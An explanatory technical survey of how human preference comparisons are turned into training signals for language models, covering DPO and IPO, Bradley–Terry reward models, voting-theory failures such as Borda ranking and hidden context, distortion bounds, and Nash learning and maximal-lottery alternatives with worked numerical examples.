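*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) traces a practical weakness of direct preference optimisation (DPO) to annotators who never make a mistake. If annotators always prefer A to B, the Bradley–Terry model can match their choices only with an infinite gap between the scores of A and B. The best policy then gives B a probability of zero whatever the weight β of the KL penalty, so the penalty no longer restrains the policy.

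This happens even when annotators are less decisive. Suppose they would choose A over B four times in five. With one label per pair, the winning response has a recorded win rate of 100%. With three labels, all three favour A about half the time. Small samples therefore make noisy annotators look noiseless, and DPO then keeps pushing the probabilities of the two responses further apart.

Reinforcement learning from a separate reward model should in theory have the same optimum as DPO. Azar and colleagues attribute its greater robustness to developers deliberately stopping reward models from fitting the data too closely. This keeps the scores finite, so the penalty still constrains the policy. DPO has no separate reward model and so lacks this safeguard.

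Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the log-odds with the win probability itself. Log-odds reward an improvement from 99% to 99.6% about as much as one from 50% to 73%, and they have no upper limit. A win probability cannot exceed 1. IPO maximises the policy's average win probability against a fixed set of alternative responses, minus the usual KL penalty. In practice this means minimising

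loss = average of [log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)) − 1/(2β)]²

Under this loss, each recorded win pulls the gap between the two log-ratios towards 1/(2β) and no further. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) observe in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* that the square keeps the policy from moving too far from its starting point, and that the DPO loss has no comparable effect. If two responses start out equally likely and one always wins, IPO gives the winner a probability of 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1, while DPO gives it 100% in both cases.

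Azar and colleagues also trained small policies with DPO and IPO. In one test with three possible responses, the data recorded A over B, B over C, and A over C once each. The DPO policy ended up giving A every time at every penalty weight they tried, while the IPO policy stayed closer to the starting distribution as the weight increased.

These tests involved three or four possible responses and no language model, so they show that the mechanism exists but not how much it matters at scale. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) reports a related problem in language models, where long DPO training can lower the training loss while making the model's output worse than it was at the start. It links this problem to how well the data cover the responses that a policy might drift towards, so excess certainty is probably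 only part of the explanation.

IPO drops the Bradley–Terry assumption about noisy choice but still maximises an average, so a developer can give up one without the other.

### How choice frequencies fix a scale

Scores that come only from choices between finished responses can contain more information than a ranking. Gerard Debreu's *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958) gives conditions under which choice frequencies determine a cardinal utility.

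The theorem has three conditions. For any pair, the two win probabilities must add up to 1. Whenever A beats B at least as often as C beats D, A must also beat C at least as often as B beats D. And there must be enough options to fill the gaps: if one option beats A 40% of the time and another beats it 80% of the time, some option must beat A at every rate in between. There is then a utility u such that A beats B at least as often as C beats D exactly when

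u(A) − u(B) ≥ u(C) − u(D)

Rearranging this inequality to u(A) − u(C) ≥ u(B) − u(D) gives the condition on four options. Only the zero point and the unit of u remain arbitrary.

Debreu did not have to assume a particular shape for the noise, whereas reward modelling assumes from the outset that it is logistic. This assumption removes the need for a rich set of options and fixes the unit of the scale, leaving only the zero point free. In both cases, if A beats B exactly as often as B beats C, then B lies halfway between A and C on the scale.

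Von Neumann and Morgenstern instead place B midway between A and C if a person is indifferent between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C. *Choice-based cardinal utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016) describes how much care it took to measure utilities this way. In 1957 Donald Davidson, Patrick Suppes and Sidney Siegel needed an event that people would treat as an even chance. Their subjects seemed to favour one side of a coin, and odd or even numbers on a die, so the experimenters engraved the faces of a die with the nonsense syllables ZEJ and ZOJ and offered gambles over a few cents. The results did not settle whether expected utility theory was correct.

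The scale inferred from choice frequencies depends on how noisy the choices are. Suppose annotators start working more carefully, and a response that used to win two comparisons in three now wins four in five. Its lead in score doubles, from 0.69 to 1.39, although the annotators' opinions of the responses and attitudes to risk haven't changed.

The noise can be interpreted in different ways. Baccelli and Mongin distinguish theorists like Luce and Suppes, who placed the randomness in the act of choosing, from others who placed it in the preferences behind the choice. In Azar and colleagues' account of preference training, it comes from which annotator is drawn. A win probability of 2/3 could mean that everyone wavers, or that two thirds of people are sure they prefer A and the rest are sure they prefer B. In the second case, the gap in score measures the size of the majority, not how much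 better anyone thinks A is.

The spacing of reward scores also depends on how we choose to represent choice frequencies. It is fixed only once we decide to represent them by differences between scores. Luce's weights, exp(r), represent the same frequencies by ratios, and averaging the weights can rank gambles differently from averaging r. Baccelli and Mongin call vNM utility "relatively cardinal" for a similar reason, since its spacing is fixed only once we decide to represent preferences by expected values.

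The two kinds of scale can differ greatly on an ordinary prompt. Suppose a user asks about the dose of a medicine. Response A is correct and clear, B is correct but clumsy, and C is fluent but gives a dangerous dose. Annotators prefer A to B nine times in ten because the difference in style is obvious, and B to C nine times in ten because one in ten misses the error. The fitted scores are evenly spaced, at 4.4, 2.2 and 0, so a coin toss between A and C has the same average score as B, but hardly anyone who understood the error would choose the toss over B.

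## The view that a single score works even when the assumptions fail

A reward model can be fitted even if the Bradley–Terry model is false. For any set of comparisons, some scores predict the choices better than others, and training searches for the best ones. Defenders accept that annotators disagree, that pooled choices can form cycles and that the noise may not be logistic. They think the best-fitting scores are still good enough to train on, mostly because they tend to put responses in a sensible order. Critics have worked out how these scores order responses and argue that the order can be wrong.

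### The closest scores for a cycle

Suppose annotators choose A over B with probability p, while the scores predict a probability q. Compared with predicting p itself, the prediction q adds

p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

to the loss for that pair. This excess loss is zero when q equals p and grows as the two move apart. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The closest scores are those with the lowest average excess loss over the whole dataset, so a pair that appears often counts for more than one that appears rarely.

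Equal scores are best for the three annotators' cycle when each pair makes up a third of the data, and their excess loss is 0.057 nats per comparison. If instead 45% of the comparisons are between A and B, 45% between B and C, and 10% between C and A, the best scores are 0.73 for A, 0.37 for B and 0 for C.

| | Win probability in the data | Predicted, equal sampling | Predicted, uneven sampling |
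|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 66.7% | 50% | 59.1% |
| B beats C | 66.7% | 50% | 59.1% |
| A beats C | 33.3% | 50% | 67.6% |

The second fit predicts that A beats C about two times in three, when A actually wins only one in three. Its average excess loss is still lower than before, at 0.035 nats, because A and C are rarely compared.

Uneven sampling can change the policy a lot. With a KL penalty of weight 0.1 and three responses that start out equally likely, the optimal policy gives each response a third of the time when all pairs are sampled equally often, but gives A 97% of the time after the uneven sampling. If A–B had been the rarely sampled pair, B would have come first instead. The annotators' preferences are the same in every case, so the developer's choice of pairs determines which response comes first. Asking people to rank a whole list, as Ouyang and colleagues did, avoids this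 within a prompt because each list contributes every pair once.

### Why the order follows the Borda score

With equal sampling, the order of the fitted scores has a simple description. At the lowest point of the loss, every response a satisfies

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ p(a, b)

where both sums run over the other responses b and p(a, b) is the probability that a beats b. In words, the number of wins that the scores predict for a response equals the number it actually gets. Now add 1/2 to both sides, as if each response also played itself. The left side becomes the same increasing function of r(a) for every response, so a response with more wins must have a higher score.

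A response's Borda score is its number of wins divided by its number of opponents. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the fitted scores rank responses in the same order as the Borda scores when every pair is equally likely to appear. The fitting includes a small penalty on large scores, so that a solution exists even if one response wins every time.

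This result supports the defenders in one respect, since a cycle among a few responses need not distort the rest of the ranking. For example, we can add two responses to the three in the cycle: D, which beats every other response 90% of the time, and E, which loses to every other response 90% of the time. The fitted scores are then 1.93 for D, 0 for A, B and C, and −1.93 for E. Because of the cycle, A, B and C get the same score, but D is still clearly best and E clearly worst.

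### Splitting comparisons into a ranking and a cyclic part

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) introduced a method, now known as HodgeRank, for measuring how much of a dataset a ranking explains. It finds the scores whose differences best fit the data by squared error. The part of the data that these differences cannot reproduce is the cyclic part.

Suppose A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and A beats C 66.7% of the time. There is no majority cycle, but the log-odds of A beating C do not equal the sum of the log-odds of A beating B and of B beating C.

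| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds in the data | 2 log 2 | 2 log 2 | log 2 |
| Ranking part | log 2 | log 2 | 2 log 2 |
| Cyclic part | log 2 | log 2 | −log 2 |

The ranking part fits the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with A beating B and B beating C two times in three, and A beating C four times in five. The cyclic part is exactly the three annotators' cycle. The squared entries in each row add up to 9(log 2)² for the data, 6(log 2)² for the ranking part and 3(log 2)² for the cyclic part, so the ranking accounts for two thirds of the data's sum of squares and the cycle for one third.

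The cyclic part has two components. One comes from loops of three responses in which every pair has been compared. The other, called the harmonic part, comes from longer loops with comparisons missing in the middle. For example, if annotators compare four responses only in a ring, any inconsistency is harmonic. The method also works on win probabilities instead of log-odds. If every pair is compared equally often, the resulting scores are the Borda scores, up to a shift and a change of unit. If some pairs are compared more often than others, or not at all, the scores are a generalisation of the Borda scores.

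Dong and colleagues prove that when a network can tell all responses apart, the best scores have an excess loss of at most one eighth of the average squared cyclic part of the log-odds. For the three annotators this limit is 0.060 nats, close to the actual 0.057. Because the limit grows with the square of the cyclic part, weak cycles add very little loss. If each response beat the next only 55% of the time, the excess loss would be 0.005 nats. A defender can fairly conclude that mild inconsistency barely affects the fit, although the example of uneven sampling shows that a small excess loss can accompany a large change in the policy.

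### When a correct order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order. Their argument rests on weaker assumptions than the Bradley–Terry model. They assume that every response has a true utility and that annotators are more likely to choose correctly when the gap between the two responses' utilities is larger. The logistic curve and Thurstone's bell curve both fit this description, as do many others. They prove that, under these assumptions, a model that agrees with nearly all the annotators' choices also puts nearly all pairs in the true order.

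That theorem requires more than 85% agreement. The reward models that Ouyang and colleagues trained predicted about 72% of choices, so the guarantee doesn't apply to data like theirs.

The classifier that Sun and colleagues propose as an alternative takes one response at a time and estimates its chance of beating a random opponent. If opponents are sampled evenly, this chance is the Borda score. The classifier would therefore give A, B and C equal scores on the three annotators' cycle, just as the Bradley–Terry fit does.

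The defence works well against the objection that the model assumes the wrong noise distribution. It is weaker when annotators really disagree, because it assumes that a true ranking exists.

### Single labels and majority winners

If there is no true order, one might still want the scores to agree with majority preferences. A response that beats every other response by a majority is called a Condorcet winner, and the Bradley–Terry fit can fail to put it first. Suppose three annotators rank three responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by three votes to two, and B beats C unanimously. The Borda scores are 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C, so the fit puts B first. It predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, although A wins 60% of their comparisons.

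Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why training works so well in practice if it violates such a basic requirement. They answer that developers usually collect only one label per comparison. Their analysis assumes that exactly one annotator labels each pair of responses to a prompt, possibly a different annotator for each pair, and it allows the labels to form cycles. Every recorded win rate is then 0 or 1, and a response's Borda score is the share of its comparisons that it won. A response that won all of them must therefore come first, and if the labels form a consistent ranking, the fitted scores reproduce the whole ranking.

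The theorem is correct, but it concerns the response that wins in the recorded labels, which may not be the one most annotators would prefer. Suppose A would beat each of eight other responses in 60% of comparisons, and a different annotator labels each pair. The chance that A wins all eight recorded comparisons is 1.7%, and with three opponents it is 22%. In projects like that of Ouyang and colleagues, where one person ranks the whole list, the recorded winner is that person's favourite.

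A network also pools evidence across prompts. If it is trained on a thousand similar prompts with one label per pair, minimising the average loss has much the same effect as collecting a thousand labels per pair for one prompt. The pooled rates are then no longer 0 or 1, and the order again matches the population's Borda scores. The theorem therefore best describes a reward model that fits each prompt separately, which is not what developers want.

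When each pair has several labels, Xiao and colleagues suggest replacing them with the majority's choice before fitting. The fit then ranks responses by how many majorities they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. In the five-annotator example, this puts A first. But this method treats a 51% majority the same as a 99% one, and the responses in the three-annotator cycle still tie because each wins one majority.

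### What the scores hide about disagreement

B might be the better choice for the five annotators if we judge by average utility rather than only by majority. Suppose the three who rank A first value A, B and C at 1, 0.9 and 0, while the other two value them at 0, 1 and 0.5. B then has an average utility of 0.94, against 0.6 for A. But if the first group values B at only 0.1, B's average falls to 0.46 and A is better. The rankings are identical in the two cases, so comparisons alone aren't enough to distinguish them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method that turns comparisons into scores by a fixed rule can always recover the order of average utilities, even with unlimited data. They also prove that the fit can get this order wrong even when a majority ranks every pair in that order, as in the second case.

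They trace the problem to "hidden context", which is anything that affects a choice but isn't included in the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, mood or instructions. Their example is an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is US government aid for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from an answer that mentions the grant, while 20% gain 10. Mentioning it is worth 1.2 units on average. But the answer that leaves it out wins 80% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it 1.39 higher, and training teaches the assistant not to mention the grant.

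A Borda score depends only on where people rank a response, not on how strongly they prefer it. It equals the share of other responses that a person ranks below the given one, averaged over everyone. Someone who desperately needs a response can do no more than rank it first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this can also be an advantage, since a rule that gave full weight to intense preferences could let a few extreme people dominate.

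The fit still ranks responses by average utility if hidden context only adds independent noise to each response, with the same well-behaved distribution. The ranking can fail when people agree about some responses and disagree about others. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this with simulated options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 were always worth their number, while the rest were worth either twice their number or nothing, with equal probability. An option numbered 0.79 wins 89% of its comparisons, while one numbered 0.9 wins only half despite its higher average utility. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda scores and departed from the average utilities.

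Borda's rule also rewards strategic answers. If the three annotators who favour A pretend to prefer C to B, B's Borda score drops from 0.7 to 0.4 and A comes first.

The same researchers looked for these effects in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which annotators judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer.

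| Training data | How often the model scored the harmful answer above the safe one | Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The proposed remedy is to predict a distribution of scores for each response and judge the response by the low end. One version cut harmful preferences to 13.4%, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness. Mixing two goals clearly affected the scores, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of Borda's rule, because any single score fitted to both halves might have given results between those of the two specialised models. The remedy does show that the comparisons contained information about disagreement that a single score discarded.

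### Unanimous preferences and limited reward models

So far each response could have any score, but a real reward model computes its scores from features of the text, which creates another way to fail. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Ge, Halpern and colleagues study reward models that take a weighted sum of fixed features. They test whether fitting these models satisfies two requirements from voting theory. Under Pareto optimality, a response that everyone prefers to another must score higher. Under pairwise majority consistency, if some reward function agrees with the majority on every pair, the fitted model must produce the same ranking as that function. Fitting with the Bradley–Terry loss can violate both requirements, as can fitting with many similar losses.

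With five annotators, a violation of the majority requirement is expected. The failure on unanimous preferences is more surprising, because fitting unrestricted scores to complete rankings would never cause it. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains this failure with a case that needs only one annotator. In a numerical version of that case, each response has two features, and the annotator's utility is the second feature plus 0.2 times the first.

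| Response | Features | Annotator's utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.2 |
| B | (0, 0) | 0 |
| C | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.008 |

A single annotator prefers A to C and C to B. Suppose the reward model has two weights whose squares must add up to 1. Two of the three comparisons involve A, which differs from B and C almost entirely in the first feature, so the loss is lowest when that feature gets nearly all the weight. C then scores below B, although the annotator prefers C.

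With several annotators, the weights don't need an imposed limit. Where people disagree, a wide gap between two scores produces a large loss on the comparisons that go the other way. Fitting therefore keeps the weights small and uses them for the most common and largest differences.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a more flexible model does not necessarily solve this. For polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded weights, there is a dataset on which the fitted model reverses a unanimous preference. They conjecture that the same holds for transformers, the type of network behind language models. The two options in the reversed pair are almost identical in these constructions, so the theorems show that the failure can happen, but not that it is common or serious.

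Changing the data can help. A fit with linear rewards respects every unanimous preference if at least two voters differ and the differences between compared responses have equal length and are spread evenly across all directions of the feature space. Rescaling can make the lengths equal, but covering the directions evenly is harder. For that, Hollender and Kraiczy suggest reweighting comparisons or collecting new ones, though they don't prove that any practical scheme is sufficient.

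The majority requirement fails even with these ideal data, but Micha and her co-authors question in the 2024 paper whether it is desirable. If 51% of voters favour one direction and 49% another, the requirement forces the reward to follow the first group completely, and a shift of two points would reverse the result. Micha (2025), a summary of that paper under the same title, concludes more firmly that it may be time to reconsider which methods developers use when people have different values, since a variant of the Copeland rule satisfies both requirements.

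### How much average utility can be lost

Voting requirements can show whether a method can go wrong, but not by how much. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this with a method's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility the method's policy achieves. The best possible distortion is 1. In the paper's model, each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and picks x over y with probability σ(k(u(x) − u(y))), where k measures how sharply choices respond to utility. With k = 5, a user picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 in 99.3% of comparisons.

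Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose k = 5, and 20% of users value A at 1 and every other response at 0. The other 80% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. A then wins almost exactly half its comparisons against each other response, and the other responses also tie among themselves. The data look like coin tosses, yet A has an average utility of 0.2 and the others only 0.08. The minority's strong preference has too little effect on the win rates, because a user can't choose A more than 100% of the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user gives one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

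(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

which is about 2.5 at k = 5. Critics can't blame this part of the loss on the single score.

RLHF can do worse than this minimum. Without a limit on how far the policy may move, RLHF's distortion is at least about k for large k and at most the square of the expression above, which is 6.4 at k = 5. With such a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in k. A method that treats alignment as a game between two policies achieves the minimum with or without the limit.

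The exponential case depends on uneven sampling. Let k = 10, and suppose nearly all users value A at 0.1, B at 0 and C at 1, while one user in 5,000 values B at 1 and the others at 0. C usually beats both A and B, but B beats C slightly more often than A does because of the rare users who prefer B. If nearly all the comparisons involve C, the fit scores B above A. This does no harm as long as the policy can choose C. But if the starting model almost never produces C and the policy must stay close to that model, the policy has to choose between A and B. Training then makes it choose B, although A is worth 500 times as much on average.

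This example is extreme, because the fit makes the mistake only if A and B are each compared with C more than 20,000 times as often as with each other. Developers often draw the responses to be compared from the model they are about to train, so the pairs in the data roughly match what the policy can produce. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF's distortion can be when the match is exact. Their result gives developers a good reason to keep the two distributions close, but it is weak evidence that ordinary training loses this much utility.

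### Richer features and visible cycles

The excess loss also depends on which responses the network can distinguish. Dong and colleagues split it exactly into two parts. The embedding loss comes from predicting an average over pairs that the network cannot distinguish. The agreement cost is the remainder, which arises because no single score can reproduce those averages.

The three annotators' cycle illustrates the split. If the features distinguish all three responses, the embedding loss is zero and the agreement cost is 0.057 nats. If the features merge A and C, then A beats B two times in three and C beats B one time in three, which averages to one half. Equal scores fit this average exactly, so the agreement cost falls to zero. But the embedding loss rises to 0.057 nats, so the predictions are as bad as before even though the cycle is no longer visible.

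Dong and colleagues prove that as features become more detailed, a bound on the embedding loss falls while a lower bound on the agreement cost rises. Their experiments on the Jester (jokes), Sushi and MT-Bench (chatbot answers) datasets followed this pattern.

They conclude that a reward model's features can be too rich, because the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Cycles alone cannot explain this. A model with richer features can still give the same scores as one with coarser features, so adding detail cannot raise the lowest achievable loss. Any rise must come from something else, such as limits on the scores or a fitting procedure that stops short of the best solution. As detail is added, however, more of the remaining error will come from disagreements that no single score can express.

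## The view that pairwise preferences should replace the single score

A reward model turns people's comparisons into one number per response, but some researchers would rather model the comparisons directly. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposes a preference model, a network that reads a prompt and two responses together and outputs the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. It can start as a language model prompted to pick the better of two texts and then be trained on human choices. For the three annotators' cycle, it can output 2/3 for A over B, for B over C and for C over A, because its outputs don't have to come from differences between scores.

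This also makes the result depend less on which pairs annotators compare. Uneven sampling of this cycle changed which response had the highest fitted score. A preference model with enough data would still output 2/3 for each pair, but Munos and colleagues acknowledge that with limited data its estimates can depend on how often each pair appears.

Training a policy without scores requires a new target. When preferences form a cycle, no response in it beats all the others, so the policy can't be trained to give the best one. Munos and colleagues instead look for a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time.

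### The preference game

Two players each choose a policy, and each policy produces a response to the same prompt. The first player's payoff is the probability that people prefer the first response:

P(π beats π′) = Σ π(y) · π′(y′) · P(y beats y′)

where the sum runs over all pairs of responses. The second player's payoff is one minus this. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing policy alone. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that one exists if the players may randomise. Because the players are in identical positions, an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every rival.

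Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda score | Probability in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 70% | 40% | 0.55 | 1/4 |
| B | 30% | 50% | 60% | 0.45 | 1/4 |
| C | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.50 | 1/2 |
| Equilibrium policy | 50% | 50% | 50% | | |

In a cycle of three, the equilibrium gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, while B beats C and C beats A 60% of the time. The margin between A and B is then twice each of the others, so C gets twice the probability of A or B. If C were less than twice as likely as B, a rival could gain by always playing A.

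A reward model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison scores A at 0.13, C at 0 and B at −0.13. Without a KL penalty, the best policy for these scores always outputs A, but a policy that always outputs C beats it 60% of the time.

Munos and colleagues also define a version of the game in which each player pays a KL penalty. It has exactly one equilibrium, which satisfies

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(P(y beats π\*)/β) / Z

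This is the formula for the optimal RLHF policy, except that it uses a response's win rate against the policy itself instead of the response's score. If the three responses start out equally likely, the equilibrium probabilities of A, B and C are 37%, 24% and 39% at β = 0.1, and 27%, 23% and 50% at β = 0.01. At β = 0.1, the reward model's policy gives A about 75% of the time.

The game and the score can rank policies differently even when the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three responses have scores of 0, 2.20 and 0.69, and a constraint makes the first response twice as likely as the second. A policy that gives only those two responses has an average score of 0.73, which is higher than the third response's 0.69, but the third response beats that policy in 50.5% of comparisons. Always giving the second response would be best by either standard,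 so the conflict matters only if something prevents this, as the constraint does here.

### Fishburn's utility and maximal lotteries

In 1982, the decision theorist Peter Fishburn published a theory of choice between lotteries that doesn't require preferences to be transitive. It assigns a number φ(p, q) to each pair of lotteries, rather than a utility to each lottery, and a person prefers p to q when φ(p, q) is positive. The function φ is skew-symmetric, meaning that φ(q, p) = −φ(p, q), and bilinear, meaning that its value for two lotteries is the probability-weighted average of its values for pairs of their outcomes. Expected utility theory is the special case in which φ(p, q) is the difference between the expected utilities of p and q.

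Fishburn's theory keeps completeness and continuity but replaces independence with weaker conditions. For example, someone who prefers p to both q and r must also prefer p to any mixture of q and r.

The preference game fits this theory exactly, with φ(π, π′) = P(π beats π′) − 1/2. The preferences in the game can violate transitivity and independence. In the example above, A beats B 70% of the time, but a 50/50 lottery between A and C ties with a 50/50 lottery between B and C. If C's share rises to 75% in both lotteries, the one containing B wins 52.5% of the time. Independence would require the lottery containing A to win in both cases.

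Training on the game therefore drops two of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) axioms but still makes an assumption about lotteries, because it evaluates a policy by its average win probability. As a result, a rare disaster counts only in proportion to its frequency.

The equilibrium comes from voting theory, where it is now called a maximal lottery. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), Germain Kreweras first considered it in 1965, and Fishburn independently proposed it and studied it in more detail in 1984. A lottery over candidates is maximal if the average majority margin of a candidate drawn from it over one drawn from any other lottery is never negative. Such a lottery can be found efficiently by linear programming.

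Some authors count only which option wins each majority vote, not by how much. In the example, that would give A, B and C a third each, while using log-odds as payoffs would give them 24%, 24% and 51%. So even without a single score, someone still has to decide how much a 70% win is worth compared with a 60% win.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, prove that the equilibrium of the preference game is a maximal lottery, provided that people who are indifferent choose at random. In voting theory, Kenneth Arrow proved that no way of combining individual rankings into a group ranking meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Maura-Rivero and colleagues favour maximal lotteries because this is provably the only rule that meets the corresponding conditions when the outcome may be a lottery.

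The researchers tested the idea by asking Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, for its favourite colour out of red, green and blue. Simulated populations supplied 2,048 comparisons for each test. The researchers trained one copy of the model with a reward model and another copy with a self-play method that approximates the maximal lottery.

| Simulated population | Reward model | Self-play |
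|---|---|---|
| Two rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | Almost always red | Almost always blue |
| The same people without green | Almost always blue | Almost always blue |
| One each of three rankings that form a cycle | Always one colour, green in the reported run | Each colour about a third of the time |

The first population has the same rankings as the earlier five-annotator example, where the fitted scores ranked the majority's favourite second. These results closely match the theory, but they depend on a setting with three one-word answers and a very weak pull towards the starting model.

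Maura-Rivero and colleagues take the second row as evidence that adding an irrelevant option doesn't affect self-play. This holds for options that the equilibrium never uses, such as green here. But in the example with A, B and C, removing C changes the choice between A and B from an even split to always A.

### Training towards the equilibrium

Finding an equilibrium is harder than maximising a fixed score because each response's win rate changes as the policy changes. If training starts from equal probabilities, A has the highest win rate, at 53.3%, and becomes more common. That raises C's win rate, and once C is common, B does well. The policy can circle the equilibrium without settling there. In standard methods the average of all past policies converges, but keeping that many copies of a large language model takes a lot of storage.

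Earlier researchers trained two policies against each other, which is unstable and doubles the memory needed. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) proves that one policy is enough because the game is symmetric. In its method, self-play preference optimisation (SPO), the policy produces several outputs, a person or model compares them, and each output's reward is the share of the others that it beats. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then use this reward. The average policy approaches an equilibrium, and does so faster if one option clearly beats every other.

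Their experiments used simulated choices and robot control tasks, and compared SPO with a reward model that they updated throughout training.

- With three options and three populations whose combined preferences formed a cycle, SPO came very close to the exact equilibrium across a range of population sizes. The reward model's policy typically ended up choosing a single option.
- A simulated four-legged robot had to choose where to stand on a plane, under preferences that ran in a circle around the centre. SPO kept the robot moving around a full circle, as the symmetry of the preferences suggests it should.
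- When a true reward determined every comparison, SPO matched or beat the reward model in how much data it needed.
- When the researchers reversed some comparisons at random, SPO did about as well as the reward model on some tasks and noticeably worse on others.

Swamy and colleagues explain the last result by saying that a reward model averages over many noisy comparisons, while their version of SPO used each comparison directly. Such averaging is an advantage of fitting a model to the data, although a learned preference model might provide it too. Swamy and colleagues left language models for later work.

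Munos and colleagues developed Nash-MD (short for Nash mirror descent), a method whose latest policy converges to the equilibrium, so it doesn't need to store earlier policies. During training, the policy plays against a blend of itself and the starting model. With a KL penalty of weight β, the KL divergence between the policy and the equilibrium after T updates is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). At β = 0.1, this guarantees a divergence below 0.1 after about 8,000 updates. The guarantee weakens quickly as β shrinks and assumes that training can set the probability of every response separately, which is impossible for a real language model.

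They applied a practical version to summarising Reddit posts, with Google's language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The opponent was a blend of the current policy and the starting model, with a weight that ranged from 0 (the current policy alone) to 1 (the starting model alone).

| Method | Wins against the starting model | Wins against the RLHF model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 99.0% | 50.0% |
| Self-play (blend 0) | 98.3% | 48.9% |
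| Nash-MD, blend 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| Nash-MD, blend 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% |
| Nash-MD, blend 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| Nash-MD, blend 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| Playing only the starting model (blend 1) | 94.3% | 14.8% |

The best version of Nash-MD beat RLHF about three times in five, but this is weak evidence that cycles matter. That version beat all 13 other models in the tournament, so it was not part of any cycle. RLHF and Nash-MD also learned from different models of the data, and the methods were not carefully tuned. "Nash Learning from Human Feedback" says the experiment was meant to show how the approach works in practice, not to show that it is better.

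Later theoretical work focuses on how fast these methods converge. In *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025), each update takes a trial step, computes which way the policy should move from there, and then makes that move from the original position, which counteracts the circling. Researchers measure progress by the duality gap, which reflects how much the players could still gain by changing policy. In the running example, a rival can score 10 points above an even split against a policy that always gives A, while neither player can gain by moving away from the equilibrium.

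*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies how errors in the learned preferences affect the policy. Each response is described by d known features, and a skew-symmetric matrix determines how the features of two responses interact, so the model can represent cyclic preferences. The policy plays the equilibrium for the estimated matrix. Lee and colleagues prove that its gap from the true equilibrium grows at most with the square of the estimation error, so halving the error cuts this bound to a quarter. Earlier analyses with comparably fast rates relied on the KL penalty, whereas this result holds for a broad class of penalties. One of their bounds on total loss during learning grows with the fourth power of d, so it would be very loose for the thousands of features inside a language model.

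### Giving each response a vector

A preference model that reads responses in pairs needs many evaluations. Comparing 16 responses with one another takes 120, whereas a reward model needs only 16. The order in which the network reads the two responses can also change its answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems by giving each response a short list of numbers. In the simplest version of their general preference model, response y₁ gets the pair (a₁, b₁), response y₂ gets (a₂, b₂), and

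log-odds of y₁ beating y₂ = a₁b₂ − b₁a₂

Swapping the responses reverses the sign, so the order no longer matters. If every b is 1, the formula becomes a₁ − a₂, which is the Bradley–Terry model. Placing A, B and C at equal angles around a circle of radius 0.89 represents the three annotators' cycle, because each then beats the next two times in three (log-odds of 0.69). With longer lists, the formula adds up several such terms, and with enough of them the model can represent any set of win probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

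Zhang and colleagues built four cyclic test datasets, of 216 to 363 instances each, from UltraFeedback, which rates responses for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They switched criteria between pairs, so that response A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty. A two-billion-parameter model trained on these datasets for 50 passes got 100% of the preferences right in all four when it represented responses as vectors, compared with between 50.0% and 62.9% when it used Bradley–Terry scores.

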